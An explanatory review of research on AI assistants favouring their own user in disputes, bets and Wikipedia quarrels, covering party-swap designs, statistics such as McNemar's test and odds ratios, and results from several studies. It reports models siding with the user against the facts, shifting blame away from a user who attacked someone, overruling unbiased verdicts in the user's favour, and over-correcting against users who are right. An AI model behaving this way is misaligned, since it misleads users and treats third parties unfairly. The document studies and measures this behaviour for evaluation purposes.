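| McNemar's statistic | (*t* − *a*)² / (*t* + *a*) | 324 / 30 = 10.8 |
| Paired odds ratio | *t* / *a* | 24 / 6 = 4 |

The net shift also equals the difference between the user's win rate and the other party's. The user wins once in each of the 170 consistent pairs and twice in each of the 24 pairs that flip towards the user, for a total of 218 of the 400 verdicts (54.5%). The other party wins the remaining 182 (45.5%), so the difference is 9 points.

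McNemar's test measures how likely flips this lopsided would be by chance alone. If the user's identity made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a toss of a fair coin. The probability that 30 flips would then split at least as unevenly as 24 to 6 is about 0.0014, which is the exact p-value. The statistic of 10.8 is an approximation that leads to nearly the same answer. Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

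This test does not use the 170 consistent pairs. If the same 30 flips had come from 2,000 disputes, the p-value would still be 0.0014, but the net shift would be only 0.9 points. A low p-value is evidence that the assistant favours its user, but it does not measure how often that changes a verdict.

### An odds ratio of 4 and a shift of 9 points

The paired odds ratio also leaves out the consistent pairs. It shows that when a verdict changes, it changes in the user's favor four times as often as against the user. The net shift averages over all the disputes, including the many in which the verdict didn't change.

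A mixture of clear and close disputes could produce these data. Suppose 146 of the 200 disputes are so one-sided that the assistant never changes its verdict, and the other 54 are close. In a close dispute, the assistant sides with Robin two times in three when Robin is the user, and one time in three when Sam is. The odds of a verdict for Robin are then 2 to 1 with Robin as the user and 1 to 2 with Sam as the user, so making Robin the user multiplies those odds by 4.

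The chance of a flip towards the user in a close dispute is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and the chance of a flip against the user is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. The expected counts over 54 close disputes are therefore 24 flips towards the user and 6 against, as in the example. The shift is 33 points in the close disputes and zero in the rest, so the average over all disputes is 9 points.

Many studies estimate the odds ratio with a logistic regression that has a separate intercept for each dispute:

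log-odds of a verdict for Robin = αᵢ + β × (1 if Robin is the user, 0 if Sam is)

The intercept αᵢ represents the strength of Robin's case in dispute *i*, and β is the effect of being the user. The odds ratio is exp(β). Because the intercepts account for differences between disputes, β describes the change within a single dispute, and the odds ratio is comparable to the 4 above. A researcher who pooled all the verdicts without these intercepts would compare odds of 218 to 182 with odds of 182 to 218 and get a ratio of only 1.4.

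An odds ratio can also be large when hardly any verdicts change. Multiplying the odds by 4 raises a probability of 99.6% to 99.9%. In Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues' *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), one comparison for GPT-5 mini has a net shift of 8.1 points, a ratio of flips of 5.1 and a regression odds ratio of 9.2. Under that regression, the chance of blame in a dispute with an average intercept rises from about 0.006% to 0.05%, so nearly all of the 8-point shift comes from the minority of disputes that were close to the boundary between the two verdicts. The regression also assumes that the intercepts follow a normal distribution, which the ratio of flips does not require.

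A reader told that the odds of blame rose ninefold may well think that nine times as many people were blamed. Reporting the net shift and the number of flips in each direction next to the odds ratio prevents this mistake.

### Averages that hide bias

Biases for and against the user cancel out in the net shift, but not in the mean absolute gap. For each dispute, the researcher takes one party's position and measures the assistant's support for it when it is the user's position and when it is the other party's. The difference is *dᵢ*, and the two averages are:

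mean gap = (*d₁* + *d₂* + … + *dₙ*) / *n*

mean absolute gap = (|*d₁*| + |*d₂*| + … + |*dₙ*|) / *n*

Suppose an assistant in five disputes supports a position 70% of the time when it is the user's and 30% when it is not, a gap of +40 points. In five other disputes, the figures are 32% and 68%, a gap of −36 points. The mean gap is 2 points, which looks almost impartial, but the mean absolute gap is 38 points. An assistant with a gap of +2 points in all ten disputes would have the same mean gap but a mean absolute gap of 2 points.

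Abboud and colleagues told models that the user was a law student from one of the two countries in a conflict. With GPT-OSS-20B, 23% of the 256 pairs shifted towards the user's country and 20% shifted away from it, a net shift of about 3 points. Some of these shifts may have nothing to do with nationality, because any change to a prompt can alter a model's reply.

The choice of average can also determine whether a remedy appears to work. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to discriminate by race or gender, its overall preferences between groups mostly shrank, but its answers moved further from those it gave when the prompt did not mention race or gender. The mean absolute difference from those blinded answers rose from 3.85 to 4.85 in log-odds.

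The mean absolute gap is useful only with graded answers or repeated runs, because with one verdict per prompt every gap is either 0 or 1 and the mean is just the flip rate. Random variation also inflates the measure, since absolute values cannot cancel out. An assistant that decided every dispute by tossing a coin would be impartial, but if it answered each version ten times, its mean absolute gap would still be about 18 points. More runs would shrink that figure. The researcher can measure this baseline by running one version in two separate batches and computing the gap between them. Only the part of the mean absolute gap above the baseline can be due to who the user is.

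## Marking one of two written accounts as the user's

A line such as "I am Robin" works well with a short, neutral summary, but people usually bring an assistant a story that includes their own reasons and complaints. Researchers can keep the stories and still hold the text fixed by putting both parties' full accounts in the prompt and swapping only the labels "my side" and "their side". This is the cleanest form of the party swap because the assistant has the same evidence both times.

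### Sixty disputes and 240 prompts

Christian and Mazor used this design in their January 2026 study. Their 60 disputes fall into 15 categories and include quarrels over shared property, work, inheritance, loans and child custody. For each dispute, they presented one set of facts in two first-person paragraphs, one from each party's point of view. In a dispute about dirty dishes, one flatmate describes cleaning up straight after cooking, and the other describes living with somebody whose standards are too strict.

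Every prompt contains both paragraphs, one under "My side of the story" and the other under "Their side of the story", and ends with a question about whether the model would side with "me" or with "them". Either party can be "me" and either account can come first, so 60 disputes, two assignments and two orders make 240 prompts. Christian and Mazor averaged the two orders to cancel any preference for the account that comes first, which left two figures for each dispute, one per assignment. Such a preference could also affect simpler tests, such as the bets between a user and a friend in *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026).

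They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and scored the one-word answers by their log-odds.

### Support when "mine" and when "theirs"

The word "You" means Robin in one version and Sam in the other, so the researcher converts the answers into support for one party, here Robin. Support for Robin is the log-odds of "You" against "Them" when Robin is the user, and of "Them" against "You" when Sam is the user. The user-favouring gap is support for Robin when Robin is the user minus support for Robin when Sam is the user.

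Christian and Mazor plot each dispute as a point. Its height is the model's support for one party's position when that position is "mine", and its distance along the horizontal axis is the support for the same position when it is "theirs". An impartial model would put every point on the diagonal line where the two are equal. Points above the line show a bias towards the user and points below it a bias against the user, and the vertical distance from the line is the gap. Four invented results for the flatmates show how to read the plot:

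| Support for Robin when Sam is the user | Support for Robin when Robin is the user | Gap | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | +5 | +8 | Flip towards the user |
| +4 | +12 | +8 | For Robin both times |
| +2 | +2 | 0 | For Robin both times |
| +2 | −1 | −3 | Flip against the user |

The top two rows have the same gap and lie equally far above the diagonal, but only the top row is a flip. In a flip towards the user, support is positive when the position is "mine" and negative when it is "theirs", which puts the point in the upper left quarter of the plot. This requires a gap more than twice the size of the model's average leaning in the dispute. In the top row the average leaning is 1, so the gap of 8 is well above the required 2. In the second row the average leaning is 8, so the gap would have to exceed 16.

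### Gaps of 16.10 and 9.34

The mean gap was 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 9.34 for GPT-4.1, with standard errors of 0.61 and 1.02. Both gaps are far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of disputes. All 60 of Qwen's points lay above the diagonal. GPT-4.1's were more scattered, and in a minority of disputes it leaned against the user. Its standard error implies a standard deviation of about 7.9 across disputes, so if the gaps are roughly normally distributed, about seven of the 60 were below zero.

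In a perfectly balanced dispute, a gap of 16.10 would give the user's side a probability of 99.97%, and GPT-4.1's gap of 9.34 would give it 99.1%, whichever flatmate was the user. With either gap, the model would almost always tell each flatmate that they were right. But if the model's average leaning towards Robin were 10, neither gap would be large enough to change the verdict. Finding how many of the 60 disputes flipped towards the user therefore requires counting the points in the upper left quarter.

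The figures also don't show that Qwen is nearly twice as biased as GPT-4.1, because some models give more extreme probabilities than others whatever the question, which makes all their gaps larger. The limit on the probabilities available for GPT-4.1 also makes some of its log-odds smaller than their true values.

The answer words may account for part of the gap. In the top row of the table, the log-odds of "You" are 5 when Robin is the user and 3 when Sam is, and the gap of 8 is their sum. If a model were slightly more inclined to write "You" than "Them" in any context, that habit would be counted twice in the sum and look like favouritism. A researcher could check this by labelling the accounts by name, adding a line identifying the user, and having the model answer "Robin" or "Sam" instead.

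### The blinded version as a baseline

In the blinded version, random letters replace "my side" and "their side". Christian and Mazor again ran both orders and both assignments of letters, in case the model was biased toward a letter or a position in the prompt.

With graded answers, the blinded version also shows how much each party gains from being the user. In the top row of the table, support for Robin is +5 when Robin is the user and −3 when Sam is. If support for Robin in the blinded version is +1, each flatmate gains 4 from being the user. If it is +4, Robin gains only 1 and Sam gains 7. The gap is 8 either way, but in the second case the model's answer clearly favoured Robin in the blinded version and switched to favouring Sam when Sam was the user.

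The blinded version is an imperfect baseline. The model answers with a letter instead of "You" or "Them", so a difference between the blinded and labelled versions may be partly due to the answer words. The model may also infer that a person who pastes in two first-person accounts of a quarrel is one of the people in it. Blinding hides which one, so the model can't deliberately favour the user, but it still isn't in the position of a judge whom neither party has approached.

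### Telling a model not to favour the user

An obvious remedy is to ask the model to be fair. Christian and Mazor added one of three instructions to the prompts: not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, to ignore the fact that one party was the user, or to answer as if the model did not know which party was the user.

Qwen's mean gap stayed above 11 under all three instructions. For GPT-4.1, the instructions to ignore the user's identity and to answer as if it were unknown reduced the gap to between 2.5 and 6.6, which was still statistically significant. The instruction not to be sycophantic reversed the gap, to a mean of −5.94, which in a balanced dispute would give the other party's side a probability of about 95%.

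This is over-correction. The model would now be more likely to tell a user who was in the right that they were wrong, just because they had asked for an honest answer. A study that counted only how often the model sided with its user would find a large drop and might well report the instruction as a success.

Christian and Mazor explain the failure by analogy with people, who find it very hard to work out what they would have decided without a piece of information they already have. A model that has read "my side" has no direct access to the verdict it would have given without those words. It can shift its answer away from the user, but it lacks the baseline that would show how far. The request not to favour the user may also have contributed, because a model could interpret it as a sign that the user wants the answer "Them". That would also be a form of sycophancy, and the experiment does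 not separate the two explanations.

Training can cause a similar problem with facts. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a check on 1,000 questions that models had first answered incorrectly. The researchers then had the user hesitantly suggest the correct answer and measured how often the models accepted it. They concluded that simply training models to be sceptical of users can lead them to reject true information.

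### Showing a model its own blinded verdict

Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for sending a prompt to a new copy of themselves. A model cannot erase the user's identity from its own context, but in principle it could send the copy both accounts without the labels and adopt the copy's verdict.

Qwen almost never called the tool in these disputes, and GPT-4.1 called it in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the instruction. When the models did call it, they often gave the copy too little information to judge the dispute. The researchers therefore supplied properly blinded verdicts themselves and measured whether each model followed them.

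Both models usually did, but more readily when the blinded verdict suited the user:

| Model | Followed a verdict for the user | Followed a verdict for the other party | Reported overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94% | 89% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 76% | 79% |

Qwen's three figures cannot all describe the same set of prompts, because an overall rate must lie between the two rates that make it up, and the reported 85% is below both. Each party is the user equally often, so the blinded verdict should favour the user in half the prompts, and the overall rate should be about 91.5%. GPT-4.1's figures are consistent. Either one of Qwen's figures is wrong, or the 85% also covers prompts without any instruction, where both models followed the blinded verdict less often. The evidence that Qwen favours its user comes from the other two rates, so it still holds if the error is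 in the 85%.

These rates are easier to interpret as verdicts than as log-odds. When the blinded copy of GPT-4.1 finds for Robin, GPT-4.1 agrees 83% of the time if Robin is the user and 76% if Sam is, a difference of about 7 percentage points. For Qwen, the difference is about 5 points. Access to the blinded verdict left far less bias than any of the instructions alone, but the remaining bias was statistically significant in every condition.

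Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they saw an unbiased answer and overruled it in the user's favour. The rates support a weaker conclusion. GPT-4.1 overruled 24% of the verdicts against the user, but also 17% of those in the user's favour, which sycophancy would not explain. A model would produce the same pattern without any intention to please if it treated the blinded verdict as good but not decisive evidence and combined it with its own biased reading of the dispute.

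The method takes more time and money because it requires extra requests. It also leaves a readable record, so anyone who checks the conversation can see what the copy was asked and whether the model followed its verdict. Christian and Mazor suggest a variation in which the model deletes the identifying details from the conversation and continues as the blinded judge itself.

### Invented quarrels and older models

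The researchers designed each of the 60 disputes so that both sides had an arguable case, rather than sampling the disputes people bring to assistants. Everyday disputes probably include more one-sided cases, in which favouritism changes fewer verdicts. People also normally give an assistant only their own account, but the models in this experiment favoured the user even when they had the other party's full account, so it is hard to attribute the bias to missing information.

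Because the models had to answer in one word, they also couldn't suggest a compromise, as an assistant normally could in a quarrel about dishes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the models' leaning would have appeared in a normal reply.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is from September 2024. Both are old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published results for these prompts on current assistants. The result is good evidence that a label alone can bias a model and that an instruction can reverse the bias, but poor evidence of how large the bias is today. A new run would be cheap. Where a developer does not release probabilities, collecting 20 answers to each of the 240 prompts would take 4,800 requests and would also make it possible to count changed verdicts.

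### The picking-sides test in Syco-bench

Syco-bench, a benchmark by Duffy, covers more models and more kinds of sycophancy. Its picking-sides test presents an argument between the user and a friend and scores how far the model tends to side with one of them, with positive scores for the user and negative scores for the friend. The sign is informative only if each position belongs to the user as often as to the friend. Otherwise, a model could score above zero just by siding with the better argument.

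The other three tests measure how much the model's position moves with the user's (mirroring), how much it prefers an idea because the user had it (attribution bias) and how far it goes along with delusional statements (delusion acceptance). Models differ substantially on every test, but a model's score on one only weakly predicts its score on another. *PARROT* (2025), a benchmark of how models respond to persuasion, reports correlations below 0.3 between the tests, so any two share less than 9% of their variation.

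According to Syco-bench's own page, this may be because the tests capture largely independent kinds of sycophancy, or because some of them do not measure sycophancy very well. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) lends some support to the first explanation, since it treats exaggerated praise and agreement with a user's false claim as separate behaviours, although neither is the same as taking sides in a quarrel.

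Noise would also weaken the correlations. If each test correlated only 0.5 with itself when repeated on the same models, two tests with a true correlation of 0.6 would show a correlation of 0.3. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.8.

Attempts to train sycophancy out of a model also offer evidence on how the tests relate. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran Syco-bench on Google's small Gemma-2-2B before and after several kinds of training. One used invented examples to teach the model that a statement's truth does not depend on the user's opinion. Their own method adjusted only the roughly 3% of neurons that best predicted sycophancy.

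| Gemma-2-2B | Picking sides | Mirroring | Attribution bias | Delusion acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.28 | 4.39 | 0.53 | 2.90 |
| After training on invented examples | −1.82 | −0.36 | −0.74 | 3.52 |
| After adjusting selected neurons | 0.23 | 2.68 | 0.66 | 3.30 |

Before training, the model readily adopted the user's position but slightly favoured the friend in an argument. Training on invented examples almost eliminated this mirroring, but it also made the model favour the friend more, much as the instruction had made GPT-4.1 side against its user, and made it more accepting of delusions. The neuron method reduced mirroring by less and moved the picking-sides score slightly towards the user. Small changes such as the one from −0.28 to 0.23 could be noise, but the large fall in mirroring did not bring a general fall in sycophancy. A developer who fixes one of these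 behaviours still has to test for side-taking separately.

Syco-bench also runs each model with and without the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) from the provider's web interface. According to *PARROT*, system prompts can slightly increase sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* compares consumer apps with the programming interface that researchers normally use, and notes that developers commonly tune the apps for warmth and rapport. Christian and Mazor sent GPT-4.1 their prompts through the programming interface, with a system prompt that allowed only "You" or "Them" as answers. Someone who pasted the same two accounts into ChatGPT could have seen more or less favouritism, even from the same underlying model.

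## Disputes where the right answer is known

Christian and Mazor's 60 disputes have no agreed right answer, so a flip shows that the user's identity changed a verdict but not which verdict is wrong. In some other disputes, one party is right. Suppose Robin and Sam bet on which mountain is taller, and Robin picks Everest while Sam picks Kilimanjaro. If an assistant sides with whichever of them is the user, its verdict for Sam is the corrupted one. A blinded version would not identify the wrong verdict on its own, because it shows only what the assistant would decide if neither party were the user, and that decision can also be wrong.

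### Wrongly agreeing and wrongly disagreeing

When the right answer is known, a researcher can separately count how often the assistant sides with a user who is wrong and how often it sides against a user who is right. Bias towards the user makes the first mistake more common and the second rarer. An unbiased assistant that doesn't know the answers makes both about equally often.

Overall accuracy can hide a model's shift toward agreement. In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) used 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. They asked five models either whether an answer was correct or whether a speaker who gave that answer was correct. When the question was about the speaker, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 60.2% to 75.1% on correct answers and fell from 80.3% to 67.3% on incorrect ones. Its average accuracy changed by only one point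 because it agreed more often with both correct and incorrect speakers, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Llama-3.1-8B moved slightly in the opposite direction. These shifts are not side-taking, since the speaker was not the user, but accuracy can also be split by whether the speaker is right when the speaker is the user.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, used matched pairs to study how models respond to users who argue back. They gave eight models a counterargument to the model's own answer, either as a user's reply or alongside the original answer for comparison. GPT-4.1 adopted the counterargument 36.2% of the time when it came from a user and 26.5% of the time in the comparison. The increase was about ten points both when its original answer was right and when it was wrong. Presenting the counterargument as a user's reply therefore made the model more compliant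 but no better at telling good objections from bad ones. Most of the other models also adopted the counterargument more often when it came from a user, but GPT-4o-mini did so less often.

A researcher can also rule out ignorance by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has expressed a view. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, did this with GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They attributed the same false answer to the user, to a neutral third party or to a credible source such as an expert. The models followed the credible source far more often than the user, and the user somewhat more often than the neutral third party. It made little difference whether the models were told that the user or only an independent grader would see their answers.

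Much of what looks like deference to the user is therefore a general tendency to accept claims in the prompt. Only the difference in how readily the model accepts a claim from the user and from an equally uninformed third party is due to the user, and a party swap measures that difference directly.

### A bet between the user and a friend

In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur made this swap using bets. They took 100 TruthfulQA questions, each with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and told four models that the user and a friend had bet on the answer. Each model had to name the winner as "You" or "Friend". The prompts gave no names, genders or credentials. The user bet on the correct answer in half of the prompts and spoke first in half, giving four versions of each question. Each prompt was repeated 50 times, so each model gave 20,000 verdicts.

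The table shows how often the user won, in percent:

| User's answer | Speaks first | Unbiased and accurate | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Mistral Large | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | User | 100 | 81.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| Right | Friend | 100 | 83.9 | 89.0 | 85.2 | 99.0 |
| Wrong | User | 0 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| Wrong | Friend | 0 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| Average | | 50 | 43.1 | 45.3 | 53.0 | 56.1 |

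Ben Natan and Tsur call the Gemini model 2.5 Pro in their abstract and conclusion but 2.5 Flash in their description of the models, so it is unclear which one they tested.

The user is right half the time, so should win half the bets. Gemini and GPT-4o favoured the user, while Mistral Large and Claude favoured the friend. Gemini sided with the user in 56% of the bets and the friend in 44%, a gap of about 12 percentage points. Claude favoured the friend by about 14 points.

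The two kinds of mistake show where these averages come from:

| Model | User was wrong but won | User was right but lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.4% | 17.2% |
| Mistral Large | 6.0% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 18.2% | 6.0% |

GPT-4o made the most mistakes overall, but they favored the user and the friend roughly equally. Claude made the fewest, and most of them favored the friend. It ruled against about one in six users who were right. A study that tested only users who were wrong would have missed this and ranked Claude the best of the four.

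Some of TruthfulQA's answers are debatable. The benchmark counts Finland as the correct answer for the happiest place on Earth and Disneyland as a wrong one. Such questions hardly affect the averages, because the user backs each answer equally often, but they make it less reliable to classify users as right or wrong. The significance tests treat the 50 repeats of a prompt as independent data, so the smaller differences are less certain than they appear.

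### The advantage of speaking last

All four models gave the user more wins when the user's claim came after the friend's. The order alone could have determined what a simpler test found:

| Model | User's wins when speaking first | User's wins when speaking last |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 41.8% | 44.4% |
| Mistral Large | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 50.8% | 61.5% |

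Gemini would have looked impartial if the user had always spoken first, and much more biased than it is on average if the user had always spoken last. Always having the user speak last would also have made Mistral's bias against the user look much smaller.

Ben Natan and Tsur also ran bets between two of the user's friends, to measure the effect of order when the user is not one of the bettors. Gemini departed from an even split by 6.95% in favour of whoever spoke second, and Mistral by 3.11%, while Claude and GPT-4o showed no significant preference. Their abstract states that all the models are biased towards the last answer, but this holds only for the bets involving the user.

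Ben Natan and Tsur compare how the two biases combine to constructive interference, in which overlapping waves produce a larger one. For Gemini, being the user adds 6.1 points to the fair 50%, and speaking last adds another 5.4, which gives 61.5%. When the user speaks first, they lose 5.4 points instead, which almost cancels the advantage of being the user.

This arithmetic does not show that the biases strengthen each other, because any two averages, one for speaking first and one for speaking last, can be broken down into a sum and a difference in this way. If the biases did strengthen each other, order would matter more in bets that involve the user than in bets between two friends, but Ben Natan and Tsur do not report testing this.

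A model can also favour whoever comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to choose the better of two summaries of a news article, after making them similar in length. When the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, the models changed their choice in between 24% and 53% of comparisons, depending on the model and the layout. The models mostly favoured the summary printed next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 tended to choose the second summary when the article came after both, and the first when the article came before them. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's order bias in one layout and subtract it from results in another.

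Recent models are much less sensitive than older ones to the order of the answers when one answer is clearly better. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had models judge pairs of answers to 439 questions. They measured the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places and subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

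The two findings are compatible if, as Zarei and colleagues suggest, models choose by position when they can hardly tell the options apart. The same problem is likely in close disputes, where favouritism also changes the most verdicts. Counterbalancing is therefore still necessary with current assistants. It cancels the effect of order in the average, although order can still cause flips in individual pairs. Zarei and colleagues reduced the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65% by allowing the answer "Equal" and having the models assess the summaries criterion by criterion before choosing. A test of disputes could likewise allow the verdict that neither party is more at fault.

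### The same questions without a bet

Ben Natan and Tsur also tested whether Claude and Mistral still disfavoured the user when nobody stood to lose. In one set of prompts, the user answers a friend's question and then asks the model, "Am I right?" In the other, the friend answers the user's question, and the user asks, "Is my friend right?" The answer is correct half the time in both sets, so an unbiased model should reply "Yes" equally often in each.

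The bias against the user disappeared. Three of the four models said "Yes" significantly more often to "Am I right?", and the fourth did too, but by a difference within the margin of error. The paper lists Claude both among the three and as the exception, so one of these mentions is presumably a mistake for Mistral.

Ben Natan and Tsur call the reversal "moral remorse", meaning that the models over-compensate for their sycophancy when it would harm someone else. They speculate that human raters may have taught the models to value fairness during training, but do not test this.

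A simpler explanation is possible, because the prompts differ in more than the stakes. The bet presents two competing answers, while the other prompts present only one. The answer words also differ. As with Christian and Mazor's "You" and "Them", a tendency to favor or avoid one word can look like bias, and here a slight reluctance to write "You" would count against the user. Without the bet, "Yes" supports the user in one set of prompts and the friend in the other, so a habit of saying "Yes" cancels out. Having the model answer with the bettors' names would keep the stakes and remove the problem with "You".

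### Wikipedia quarrels with one attacker

In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton (2026) used real quarrels from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles and each other's behaviour. Three crowd workers had judged whether each comment was a personal attack, and the majority decided. Farzi and colleagues kept only conversations with exactly one attack, which always came in the last comment, so each conversation has one known attacker. Conversations have two to nine speakers, with an average of 3.1.

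Four models read each conversation with the editors' usernames, then once per speaker with that speaker's username changed to "Me". Only the labels in front of the comments and the list of possible answers changed. The models answered three questions in separate prompts: whether the conversation ended in a personal attack, who made the attack, and whose behaviour was more problematic. They saw the whole conversation in the visible condition. The hidden condition left out the final comment, so they had to judge from what led up to the attack.

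The table shows how often the models named the annotated attacker when asked about blame or the attacker's identity, and how often they answered "Yes" to the remaining question.

| Question | Final attack | Usernames only | Attacker is "Me" | Someone else is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour was more problematic? | Visible | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |
| | Hidden | 48.2% | 38.3% | 54.8% |
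| Who made the attack? | Visible | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| | Hidden | 46.3% | 40.0% | 48.5% |
| Was there an attack? | Visible | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| | Hidden | 29.7% | 29.9% | 29.4% |

When the attacker became "Me", blame on the attacker fell by 8.2 points in the visible condition and 9.9 in the hidden one. The models detected an attack about as often as before, so blame did not fall simply because they missed it. Even in conversations where a model had recognised the attack, blame on the attacker fell from 67.7% to 57.7%.

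The answers are not equally certain for all three questions. The comment's label shows who made the attack, but not who behaved worse overall, because another editor may have provoked it. Farzi and colleagues therefore use the attacker only as a stand-in for the person most to blame. The fall in blame is still evidence of bias, since the conversation stayed the same, but a model that blames somebody else is not necessarily wrong. In the hidden condition, the model has not seen the comment, so a "Yes" to the question about an attack is a guess, and the 29.7% does not measure accuracy.

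Farzi and colleagues also calculate a corruption rate, the share of verdicts against the attacker that changed when the attacker became "Me". For blame, it was 26.8% in the visible condition and 40.6% in the hidden one. These rates evidently include some verdicts that change from one run to the next whatever the label. On the hidden version of the yes-or-no question, 17.1% of the "Yes" answers changed, although the overall share of "Yes" answers did not fall.

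### Differences between the four models

The averages conceal a wide range. These are the results for blame with the attack visible:

| Model | Blamed attacker, usernames only | Blamed attacker, attacker is "Me" | Change in points | Blamed "Me" when someone else attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 42.8% | −19.6 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% | 45.2% | −18.2 | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.9% | 56.8% | −3.1 | 21.1% |
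| GPT-4.1-mini | 77.9% | 75.8% | −2.1 | 13.8% |

Llama and Qwen account for most of the effect. The unweighted average of the four changes is 10.8 points, compared with the 8.2 reported for all the models together, so the overall figure does not weight the models equally.

Llama's result is the most striking because it extends to the factual question of who made the attack. The text included the attack, and Llama correctly named the attacker 76.2% of the time when the text used usernames, but only 52.1% when the attacker was "Me". Qwen's accuracy on this question fell by 5.0 points, while GPT-4.1-mini's and Mistral's rose slightly.

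Mistral blamed an innocent "Me" about twice as often as Llama did, so the small change in its verdicts seems to reflect a general tendency to choose "Me" as much as good judgment. GPT-4.1-mini identified the attacker most reliably, and its verdicts changed least. But when the attack was hidden, it blamed an innocent "Me" in 25.1% of cases, the highest rate of the four models. It also answered each prompt only once, while the others answered ten times.

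The label "Me" may account for part of the effect. It could refer to the user or to the model, and a model might avoid it because of that ambiguity. The yes-or-no question does not include "Me" as an answer, so its stable results do not rule out this explanation.

The order of the options may matter too. In the example prompts that Farzi and colleagues print, "Me" is always the last option, so the attacker is listed last when the narrator is the attacker and first when the other speaker is. A model that tends to pick the first option would seem to protect the narrator. Farzi and colleagues argue that order cannot explain their results because the comments stay in the same sequence, but this does not rule out an effect from the order of the options. A new run could keep the usernames, add a line identifying which editor is the user, and list the options in every order.

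### Finding the culprit by elimination

When someone other than the attacker became "Me", blame on the attacker rose by 3.8 points in the visible condition and 6.6 in the hidden one. This apparent improvement doesn't require a better understanding of the quarrel, because in a conversation between two people, a model that avoids blaming "Me" can only blame the attacker, which is the right answer.

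Farzi and colleagues tested this by comparing conversations with different numbers of speakers. Suppose an assistant picks a culprit at random from *n* speakers, but never picks "Me". Making an innocent speaker "Me" raises its chance of naming the attacker from 1/*n* to 1/(*n* − 1), a gain of 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)):

| Speakers | Chance with usernames only | Chance when an innocent speaker is "Me" | Gain in points |
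|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 100.0% | 50.0 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 16.7 |
| 4 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 8.3 |
| 6 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 3.3 |

The real models do not guess at random or avoid "Me" completely, so their gains are smaller, but those gains also shrink as the number of speakers grows. In the visible condition, the gain fell from 13.1 points with two speakers to −0.7 with six. In the hidden condition, it fell from 16.2 to 1.1. If the gain came from understanding the quarrels better from an innocent person's point of view, it would have no obvious reason to disappear in larger groups.

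The paper labels these gains as results for the question of who made the attack. But they run from 13.1 points to just below zero, which is hard to reconcile with the average gain of 0.0 points on that question in the visible condition. They fit the blame question better and may have been mislabelled. The argument about elimination applies to either question.

Every dispute is between two speakers, Robin and Sam, so an assistant that always sides with its user will be correct whenever the user is right. Correct verdicts for the user are therefore evidence of good judgment only if the assistant also rules against users who are wrong. Gemini gave the bet to 99% of users who were right and spoke last, but also to 23.9% of users who were wrong and spoke last.

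### Why the two studies disagree

Ben Natan and Tsur found two models that were biased against the user, while Farzi and colleagues found that all four models they tested blamed the attacker less when the attacker was "Me". The studies have no model in common. Both tested a Mistral model, but one used Mistral Large and the other used the much smaller Mistral-7B.

The difference between the tasks may matter just as much. A user who loses a bet has made a factual error, while a user who is blamed for a quarrel has behaved badly. Developers train assistants to correct false claims, and an assistant could apply that training too strictly in a bet but still be reluctant to criticise its user's conduct. Farzi and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because the label changed the answers most when the question was about blame. This is only a hypothesis, though, since neither study tested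 the same model on both tasks. The answer words could also be a cause, because a model that avoids both "You" and "Me" would seem to disfavour the user in a bet and protect the user in a quarrel.

A good result on factual bets is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will be fair in a quarrel. The evidence from quarrels is also limited, because three of Farzi and colleagues' four models are small, and GPT-4.1-mini hardly changed its verdicts. The larger GPT-4.1 had a large gap in log-odds when Christian and Mazor gave it two written accounts, but those disputes had no clear culprit.

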